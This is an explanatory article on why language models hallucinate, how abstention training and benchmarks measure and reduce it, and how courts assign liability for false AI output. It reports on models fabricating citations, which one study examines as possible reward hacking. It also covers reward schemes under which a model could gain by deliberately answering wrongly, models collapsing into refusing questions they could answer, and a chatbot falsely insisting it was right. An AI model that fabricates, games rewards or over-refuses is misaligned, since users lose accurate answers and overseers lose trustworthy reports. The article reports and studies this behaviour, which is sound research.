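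In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether this kind of scoring would favour a simple way of reducing hallucinations. They had a model answer each SimpleQA question twice, then asked it whether the answers agreed. If they didn't, the model abstained. This would probably have caught the birthday error, since DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time. The table compares results with and without the check. The last two columns show scores with a one-point penalty for errors, which the question expressed as an equivalent half-point reward for abstaining.

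| Model | Share correct, ordinary question | The same, with the check | Score with the rule stated | The same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model but also lowered every model's ordinary accuracy score. When the researchers deducted points for errors and told the models about the penalty, the check raised all four scores. Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself, because the check also raised all four scores when the researchers deducted points without telling the models. Stating the rule had a separate benefit, raising Grok 4's penalised score from 0.02 to 0.22 without the check.

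But the models were far from following the rule perfectly. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Even with an instruction on when to abstain, a model needs a sound estimate of its own confidence. Users also rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that does well on such a test may still guess when answering ordinary questions.

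### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The result in Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), applies only to calibrated models, so it doesn't rule out a system that never hallucinates. The 2025 paper describes one that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala says that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

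Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They call a model innovative if it gives some probability to statements that aren't in its training data, and they prove that an innovative model almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are a million plausible statements that the model hasn't seen, and only 1,000 of them are true. If nothing in the training data helps distinguish the true ones, each new statement the model makes has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being true. A larger corpus doesn't solve this as long as the model still makes statements that aren't in it.

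The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers, but not for sums. A model that has never seen "3,417 + 2,288 = 5,705" can use what it has learned about addition to rate 5,705 as more likely than 5,706. The result is therefore strongest for arbitrary facts. It also leaves room for abstention, since a model that repeats what it has seen and otherwise gives a stock "I don't know" from its training data produces no new statements.

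Another group of proofs concerns breadth, or how much of the range of valid text a model can produce. In a 2024 paper, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan imagined a learner that sees only valid sentences from an unknown language and is never told about its mistakes. Das and Srivastava describe their result as encouraging because the learner can eventually produce new sentences that are all valid, even though it may never work out what the language is. But it may do so by keeping to a safe part of the language. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work and a 2025 paper by Kalavasis and others as showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or miss part of what is valid.

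A medical chatbot that gave only the most standard advice would seldom be wrong, but it would never mention a rare treatment that was right for a particular patient. A chatbot that abstained wouldn't mention the treatment either, although the patient would at least learn that it had no answer. These proofs are therefore compatible with Vempala's claim. A developer can build a model that never hallucinates, but not one that also answers every question people might reasonably ask.

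Some researchers argue instead that hallucination is inevitable because no program can solve every problem in a reasonable time. For instance, a model can't decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key. But it can say that it doesn't know what the message says, and Kalai and colleagues count that as a valid answer.

Abstaining well might also be easier than knowing more. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. Even with better search, a model needs this judgment, because a search can fail, and right-or-wrong grading then still rewards a guess.

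### Fabricated citations: missing knowledge or incentive?

According to the theory, a model gives a false answer because it lacks the fact and because its training or testing rewards a guess. Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while failing at what it is supposed to measure, for example by producing references that look scholarly but don't exist. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

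Naboulsi wrote 900 questions about American federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but little-cited ones, and a third had no correct citation. A model is unlikely to have memorised the obscure works, so it lacks the knowledge in both of the last two groups. If missing knowledge were the only cause of fabrication, the model should behave similarly in both. Naboulsi predicted that if training rewarded fabrication, each stage of post-training would raise the fabrication rate most sharply for the obscure works.

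The main analysis covered 12 versions of three open-weight model families, saved at successive stages from base model to finished assistant. For the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8 per cent in the base models to 56.7 per cent in the finished ones. But fabrication also rose for the other questions, and the predicted extra rise for obscure works didn't appear. With 12 models the study had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi added three more models, which raised that chance to 83 per cent, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction.

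A prompt asking for at least two citations had a much clearer effect, raising the fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34 to 74 per cent. Longer answers have more room for false references, so Naboulsi also asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. About 45 per cent of those answers contained fabricated citations, so length explains only part of the increase.

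In the three original base models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9.0 to 0.8 per cent. Base models seldom cited anything, so the drop isn't evidence that they were more honest. In the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models added later, asking for citations raised the rate from 48 to 72 per cent, much as in a finished assistant.

Naboulsi then tested whether a careless judge would reward this behaviour. He trained a program to tell base models' answers from finished models' answers using only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether they looked properly formatted. On a model family it hadn't seen, the program chose the finished model's answer 86 per cent of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that fell to 52 per cent, barely above chance. A judge who rewards citations without checking them would therefore favour the models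 that fabricate more, mainly because they cite more.

This shows that such a reward could encourage fabrication, not that it did. Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven". A simpler explanation is that post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that tries to supply two citations it doesn't have will invent them even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. The timing supports this explanation. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after fine-tuning and about 17 times as high after preference tuning. Fine-tuning uses no judge's ratings, so most of the rise came before judges could have rewarded false citations. However, the example answers used in fine-tuning might have come from models that had already been through preference tuning, so judges' ratings could still have had an indirect effect.

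The rates are also less certain than the differences between them. An AI judge with web search decided most of the doubtful cases, and in a check against 150 labelled citations it found 78 per cent of the fabricated ones. Naboulsi did all the labelling himself. The study included only open models, none with more than 72 billion weights.

Another result suggests that models could make better use of information they already have. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, a linear probe on the model's activations distinguished fabricated citations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.89. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance, so the signal seems to be specific to citations. The result doesn't show that the model uses this signal when it writes.

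To find out whether rewards cause fabrication, a researcher would have to change the reward during training. One could take two copies of the same base model, reward one for including citations and the other only for including citations that exist, and compare how often each invents citations. Naboulsi leaves this kind of experiment to future work.

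## Training models to say "I don't know": methods and measured results

If models guess because training and tests reward guessing, developers should be able to reduce hallucination by changing the reward. But a model can avoid errors by declining questions it could have answered correctly, so a good method has to remove wrong answers without losing many right ones.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on two small open-weight models. The training used 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, on new questions from the same collection and on biomedical questions, which weren't part of the training.

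| Training | Search questions: right | Declined | Wrong | Biomedical questions: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to decline when unsure | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 0.3 | 43.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 40.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 27.9 | 65.6 | 6.5 |
| Preference tuning | 28.7 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 43.3 | 27.6 | 29.1 |
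| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, three rewards | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 57.0 | 4.0 |
| KARL, the team's own method | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 57.7 | 32.8 | 9.5 |

### Fine-tuning and preference tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers increased hallucination. Wrong answers rose from 55.3 to 60.0 per cent for Llama and from 44.5 to 69.9 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. One reason is that none of the training examples showed a question being declined, so the models stopped declining questions.

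According to *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Gekhman and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that models learn previously unknown facts more slowly than facts consistent with what they already know, and that training on unknown facts can increase hallucination. Such examples likely do this by teaching a model to state things it has no basis for. A true example answer can therefore still increase hallucination if the person who wrote it knew more than the model.

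In refusal fine-tuning, the developer asks the model each training question several times, replaces the training answer with "I don't know" where the model's answers are unreliable, and fine-tunes on the result. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, this cut wrong answers by two thirds, but it also cut Llama's right answers by more than a third. On multiple-choice science questions, the model declined to answer 87.8 per cent of the time, and its right answers fell from 81.7 to 10.3 per cent. It had apparently learned to refuse questions in general, including ones it could answer.

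Developers can use the same information for preference tuning, by building pairs that rank a right answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. The version that Gao and colleagues tested reduced wrong answers to 40.6 per cent on search questions but raised them from 18.0 to 39.9 per cent on the science questions. A different version, which Zhang and colleagues tested on Llama 3 8B, helped slightly on search questions but increased errors on questions that require combining several facts. Both versions used pairs built in advance, which couldn't be adjusted as training changed what the model could answer.

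### Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstaining

After reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, Llama gave many more right answers but never declined to answer. A three-way reward usually gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Training with this type of reward cut wrong answers to 11.5 per cent, but right answers fell below their original level.

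In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues varied *r*, the reward for abstaining. An answer with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. They trained two small models on about 8,000 examples, using medical exam questions with four options and an added "I don't know". The last two columns show the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

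| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, neither model abstained. A random guess among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so abstaining at that reward never scores better on average than guessing. When the reward was 0.3, Granite refused every question, though it had originally answered nearly half of them correctly. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but Granite's change is too large to be due to chance.

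Granite originally declined only 0.03 per cent of open-ended mathematics questions, so reinforcement learning found almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained. The team then tried fine-tuning Granite before reinforcement learning, on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30 per cent of the answers. With this extra step, the final model's wrong answers fell from 54 to 26 per cent of questions, but its right answers also fell, from 46 to 35 per cent.

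### How a model ends up refusing everything

These experiments used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times, giving six wrong answers and abstaining twice. With the usual three-way reward, the average is −0.75, so the abstentions score 0.75 above it and the wrong answers 0.25 below. Gao and colleagues found that groups with errors and abstentions but no right answers were the most common kind affecting abstention early in training. The model learns to abstain before it learns to answer better. Once it abstains on every attempt, all the scores are equal, so the model stops learning.

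Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, offer a separate reason why the model also refuses easy questions. A model uses many of the same internal features to decide whether to answer different questions, so training it to decline hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning often include a β*D* term to limit such drift by penalising movement away from the original model, but the penalty fails to do so here.

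Let *v* be the internal score that sets the probability of answering, *s* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*v*)). For a single question, training pushes *v* by an amount proportional to

*s*(1 − *s*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

where *m* is the expected score for answering and *v*₀ is the original value of *v*. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) multiplies both the reward and the brake. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. By the time the model has nearly stopped answering, neither force is strong enough to bring it back.

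The team tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering across 500 easy questions fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94 to 97 per cent right. The probability fell this way in all three runs, but never when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

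A developer could easily miss the problem, because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops losing points. However, the researchers designed the training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse. Other teams have used three-way rewards successfully, probably in part because their models could answer enough of the training questions correctly to earn more reward by answering than by abstaining.

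KARL makes the reward depend on whether the model seems able to answer. If at least one of a group of attempts at a question is right, correct answers score 1, while errors and abstentions score −1. If none is right, abstentions score 1 and errors score −1. In the first stage of training, half the data uses a plain right-or-wrong reward, which keeps the model answering while it improves. When Gao and colleagues used the plain reward for all the first-stage data, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage did not restore the behavior.

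This rule's weakness is that it counts one lucky guess as knowledge. A model guessing at random among four options would get at least one of eight attempts right 90 per cent of the time, and the rule would then penalise it for abstaining. KARL trained on open questions, which are harder to guess.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues instead remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. After training, the deployer's software shows "I don't know" whenever *c* is below a chosen threshold. The reward is

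*αY* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, and the model does best on it by reporting its true chance of being right.

The weight *α* has to be greater than 1, or the model may gain little or nothing by answering well. If *α* is 0 and the model has a 30 per cent chance of being right, honest reporting earns 0.79 on average, but deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 1. With *α* at 2, the value the team used, honest reporting earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate error still earns 1.

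On the mixture that had caused the collapse, the 1.5-billion-weight model answered about 80 per cent of questions, up from 47 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. The confidence figure came from a linear probe on the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's stated confidence would be as reliable.

CalibraRL keeps abstention as an option but takes confidence into account. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. An answer earns

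2*y* − 1 − 0.5(*c* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An error at 90 per cent confidence costs about 1.41 points, compared with 1.05 at 30 per cent. Abstaining earns between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on how often the model's other attempts at the question were right.

Each model received five Wikipedia passages with every question. With the more elaborate reward, Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on search questions fell from 36.6 to 12.1 per cent, while its right answers barely changed, from 27.5 to 26.5 per cent. The ordinary three-way reward left more wrong answers (19.4 per cent) but also produced more right ones (33.7 per cent). Right minus wrong was about 14 points for both rewards, so the more elaborate one mostly made Llama more cautious. Qwen2.5 7B did benefit from it, with right minus wrong rising from 15.4 to 20.9 points on average across three datasets.

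### Following a confidence target

A fixed reward trains the model to one level of caution, so users can't ask for more caution on some questions than on others. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer only if their chance of being right was at least a target *t* given in the prompt, such as 0.9. They started from the *t*/(1 − *t*) penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests.

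An earlier attempt by another team failed because the model behaved almost identically at every target. He and colleagues trace this to a step in GRPO that divides each attempt's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts are wrong and half are abstentions. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a target of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9, so the attempts lie 0.5 or 4.5 points from the average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both distances 1, so the model receives the same signal for both targets.

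The team therefore dropped the division. Very large penalties could then make training unstable, so they shrank the rewards for high targets. For a target *p*, the rewards are

- (1 − *p*)^*b* for a right answer
- −*p*(1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1) for a wrong answer
- 0 for abstaining

The number *b* rises from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, the model learns to distinguish between targets from the full penalty. By the end, a right answer earns 1 − *p* and a wrong one loses *p*. At every stage, the expected reward for answering is positive if and only if the chance of being right is above *p*.

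The researchers trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion weights on 30,000 mathematical and factual questions. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate increased from about 19 to 49 per cent, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the 90 per cent target.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of question. On school mathematics, the smaller model met its targets. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, its accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the target, hardly better than the 39-point shortfall of a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. It abstained more often, but the answers it gave were still mostly wrong. The method is weakest on the kind of question that most often produces hallucinations,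 because a model can check a calculation as it works but has little to check an obscure fact against.

### Knowledge, net score and hallucination rate

To compare finished models, the testing company Artificial Analysis asks difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models can't search the web, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define three measures, where *N* is the number of questions, *c* the number right and *i* the number wrong:

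- **Accuracy:** *c*/*N*
- **Net score:** 100 × (*c* − *i*)/*N*
- **Hallucination rate:** *i*/(*N* − *c*)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions the model declined to answer.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79 per cent accuracy and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and declines or gets partly right the other 9 per cent. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get fully right, is therefore 12/21, or about 57 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, about 4 per cent.

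Carbon is more cautious, but it also gives fewer right answers. Fable 5.2, run at different settings, holds the three highest net scores. The lowest of these is 64, so Carbon's net score can be no higher than 64. Given Carbon's 4 per cent hallucination rate, its accuracy is at most about 66 per cent.

A small model, LFM3-1.7B, is close behind with a hallucination rate of 8 per cent. A model can achieve a rate this low by declining to answer nearly every question. The table compares Fable 5.2 with three invented models. The last column shows the score if each error subtracted three points instead of one.

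| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 43 |
| Cautious large model | 60% | 1.6% | 4% | 58 | 55 |
| Small model that mostly declines | 10% | 7% | 8% | 3 | −11 |
| Model that always declines | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The useless model in the last row would rank best on hallucination rate alone. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish errors from refusals. The net score combines both measures, but it assumes that one error cancels one right answer. If errors are weighted three times as heavily, the cautious model scores higher than Fable 5.2.

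When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 was more accurate than Claude 4.1 Opus, at 39 per cent compared with 36, but its hallucination rate of 81 per cent gave it a net score of about −10.

The two leaderboards aren't directly comparable. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, removing those that had become too easy, correcting faulty ones and adding new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 probably understates the progress. The leader improved mainly through higher accuracy, which rose from 36 to 79 per cent, while its hallucination rate rose from 48 to 57 per cent. The lowest hallucination rate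 of any model fell from 26 to 4 per cent, so some developers have also made their models much less likely to guess.

In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, the hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, fell from 97 per cent for o4-mini to 25 per cent for the later GPT-5-mini, although the newer model answered fewer questions correctly. The models differ in other ways too, so these figures don't measure the effect of any one training method.

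### Long answers and what retrieval adds

Short questions are easy for both the model and the grader. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests conversations that begin with one of 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines or programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. Except on the programming questions, a grading program splits the answers into individual claims, looks up the sources and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. The program's judgments matched those of human graders 97 per cent of the time on whether a source was correct and 88 per cent of the time on whether it supported the claim.

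Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the February 2026 test, hallucinated in about 60 per cent of cases without web search and 30 per cent with it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives 38.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates aren't current. Models hallucinated more later in a conversation because they built on their own mistakes.

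These rates can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience, because one test counts claims and the other counts questions. The choice of topic matters as much as the unit counted. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of about 1 per cent for GPT-5 models writing about well-documented subjects, even without search.

Retrieval, such as web search, helps most when a fact is rare in the training data but easy to find. GPT-5 with web search answers about 95 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly, so that test can hardly measure further progress. Retrieval also helps with facts that have changed since training, and it gives users a source to check.

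The model can still misread a document. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper existed would miss the error. In the CalibraRL experiments, fewer than half of the answers Llama gave to search questions were right before the extra training, even though it received five passages with each question.

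The search can also go wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a model that has to look up "MCP" (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software). If the model doesn't know the term, it might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. If the best match is a propaganda site or a planted claim, retrieval brings the falsehood into the answer. The hospital could limit its chatbot to its own leaflets, which would keep out most bad sources, but the chatbot would then have to decline questions the leaflets don't cover.

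### The cost of declining too often

Models sometimes decline questions they could have answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues sampled further attempts at questions that Llama had declined. When the model did answer, it was usually wrong on many of the questions, but it was right more than half the time on some and nearly always right on a few.

Suppose the hospital's patients ask 1,000 biomedical questions and the models perform as they did in the first table. The model trained with three rewards would answer 390 correctly and 40 wrongly, and decline 570. The KARL model would answer 577 correctly and 95 wrongly, and decline 328. KARL would give 187 more right answers but also 55 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless the harm from one wrong answer outweighs the good from about 3.4 right ones.

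For questions about medicines, an error could easily be that harmful. The calculation also depends on what happens after a refusal. If a pharmacist answers the declined questions, patients lose only time, but the hospital pays for 570 replies instead of 328. If nobody does, some patients will ask another chatbot that guesses more readily. The hospital can best weigh these outcomes, but the developer usually decides during training how readily the model declines to answer. A model that could reliably follow a confidence target would let the hospital make that decision for each kind of question.

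## Google's AI Overviews and Workday's hiring software: whom courts hold responsible

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested the word "scam" to people who typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, the summary that Google's language model writes above the search results. The overview began with "Yes" and claimed that the shop was "known for dubious business practices". It then listed signs of the supposed scam and gave advice for victims. The model had confused the shop with unrelated companies. The main source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

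The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address, so the two companies complained again through an online form. A similar summary still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The summaries eventually changed to include a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious firm. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I (2026, case 26 O 869/26) prohibited Google from repeating eight claims about the publisher and seven about the subsidiary.

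### Whose statement a summary is

German law is stricter with someone who infringes another's rights directly than with someone who only contributes to an infringement. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that a search engine showing ordinary results only contributes, so it has to act only after it receives a specific complaint about an infringement that is obvious at first glance. Google argued that this rule also covered its Overviews, because they only present information from other websites. It also argued that the publishers' complaint hadn't shown an obvious infringement.

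The Munich judges held that the Overview was Google's own statement. It answered the query in new words, under headings that none of the linked pages used, and it associated the publishers with companies that those pages never connected with them. The 2018 rule was based on the fact that no search engine can check the whole web and that people couldn't use the web without search engines. Neither reason applied to the Overview, because Google can compare a summary with the few pages behind it, and people can search without the summary.

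Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the Overview to a newspaper headline that readers can understand without the article. A publisher is liable for such a headline even if the article would correct it. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. Checking the links may not help much either. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports an analysis by the start-up Oumi in which 91 per cent of Overviews were correct, but the linked sources didn't support 56 per cent of the correct ones.

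Google then pointed to customer complaints about the publishers on review sites. Under German law, whoever makes a factual claim that damages a reputation must prove it, and the court didn't accept reviews by unknown users as proof. Some of the phrases counted as opinions, which German law normally protects even when they are harsh. The judges gave that protection little weight because the opinions rested on a false connection and an algorithm's output doesn't express anyone's conviction.

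The burden of proof also explains one of the two requests the publishers lost. They had objected to a claim that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court didn't consider the claim damaging enough to shift the burden to Google, so the publishers had to prove it false and didn't. The other request concerned a statement that didn't appear in either summary.

In effect, the court required correct output, at least where an error would damage someone's reputation. Google's general precautions were no defence, because this kind of injunction doesn't depend on fault. The judges also considered a milder rule, under which Google would have to check a summary only after a complaint. Google would have lost under that rule too, because it hadn't compared the summary with its sources after receiving a complaint.

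A warning might have helped Google, as the court noted that nothing in the Overview indicated it might be unreliable. Overviews now end with a note in small grey type that AI responses may contain mistakes, according to *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a commentary by the German law firm TCI Rechtsanwälte. The judgment doesn't make clear whether the note was there in January. The firm doubts that such an inconspicuous note would be enough, and suggests a prominent one at the top.

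The order is provisional. Courts issue these orders quickly, on evidence such as sworn statements, and full proceedings can still follow. The order doesn't award damages, but Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google told The Decoder in June that the decision was not yet final, and Xpert.Digital quotes a statement announcing a plan to appeal. No appeal court appears to have ruled yet.

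The Federal Court of Justice may address the question first in a case from Hamm, where the court has allowed an appeal. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno lists the Hamm ruling with related ones from Frankfurt and Hamburg. He sees them as converging on the principle that a company is responsible for what its AI system tells the public. They rest on different laws, though. The Hamburg ruling concerned a claim that a chatbot made up about someone, while the Frankfurt and Hamm rulings applied competition law.

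Google both built and deployed the system, so the court didn't have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. The court held Google responsible for the summaries because it had introduced the AI and offered it to users, as a deployer does, and because only Google could influence the algorithms, which is normally true of a developer. If a hospital offers patients a chatbot that runs on another company's model, the first reason applies to the hospital, but the second applies mostly to the model company.

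### Precautions and warnings in other courts

The case against Air Canada concerned only the duties of a deployer. In 2022 the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket to travel after a death in his family and claim the bereavement discount later. Another page on the website ruled this out, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) presents this defence as a lesson for other companies.

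A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defence in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Its reasoning didn't depend on who had built the chatbot. Air Canada had to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the tribunal found that it hadn't shown that it did. The link to the correct page didn't help the airline, because a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another.

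OpenAI won a case about a much more serious falsehood. Cai recounts in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit, and its answer was that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The complaint didn't mention Walters. He sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a state court in Georgia ruled for the company without a trial.

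The judge gave several grounds, each of which would have been enough to rule for OpenAI. Riehl hadn't taken the claim as fact, since ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he soon established that the claim was false. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them, and Walters hadn't identified any precaution that a reasonable developer would have added. He also admitted he had suffered no loss. The court therefore required reasonable precautions, including warnings, but not correct output.

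A Chinese court reached a similar result when a student sued the provider of a chatbot that had given him false information about a university campus. The chatbot had insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. According to Cai, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise didn't bind the provider, because AI is not a legal person. The court classed the chatbot as a service, so the provider was liable only if it had been at fault. If the court had classed it as a product, the provider would have been liable for a defect even without fault. The student lost because the provider had warned users about the chatbot's limits and had safeguards against hallucination, and because he hadn't shown any actual harm.

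The Georgia and Munich cases ended differently even though OpenAI and Google had the same role, each having built its AI product and offered it to the public. Walters wanted damages and had to prove that OpenAI was at fault, whereas the publishers wanted an order to stop and Google had to prove that its claims were true. The readers were also in different positions, since one journalist saw the claim about Walters and found out that it was false, while anyone who followed Google's own suggestion could see the Munich summary.

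Warnings also protect a chatbot's users more than the people and businesses it describes. The Chinese student had seen the chatbot's warnings before he relied on it. A warning to readers gives much less protection to a publisher that loses customers who read that it is a scam. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google in Ontario over an AI summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender, is in a similar position to the publisher.

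Courts also hold users responsible for passing on falsehoods. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge held that lawyers must check what they file, but didn't object to their using AI.

### A software supplier as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree who has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, he applied for more than 100 jobs from 2017 onwards at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and all of them turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He was also rejected for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor at the same company.

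Mobley sued Workday, which had supplied software to all the employers, instead of suing them one by one. American laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. But the laws define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. Mobley claimed that the companies had made Workday their agent by delegating to it decisions about whom to reject and whom to interview.

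Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this theory in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* in July 2024. An employer can't escape liability by delegating its hiring to someone else, and Lin held that a supplier that takes over that work can be liable too. She distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet, which only sorts applicants by criteria the employer has set.

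A question at the hearing shows why the judge was reluctant to exempt suppliers. O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?* describes a hypothetical supplier that knowingly sells employers a tool that excludes people who, like Mobley, graduated from historically Black colleges. The employers don't know about the exclusion, so they wouldn't have intended to discriminate. If the supplier weren't covered either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

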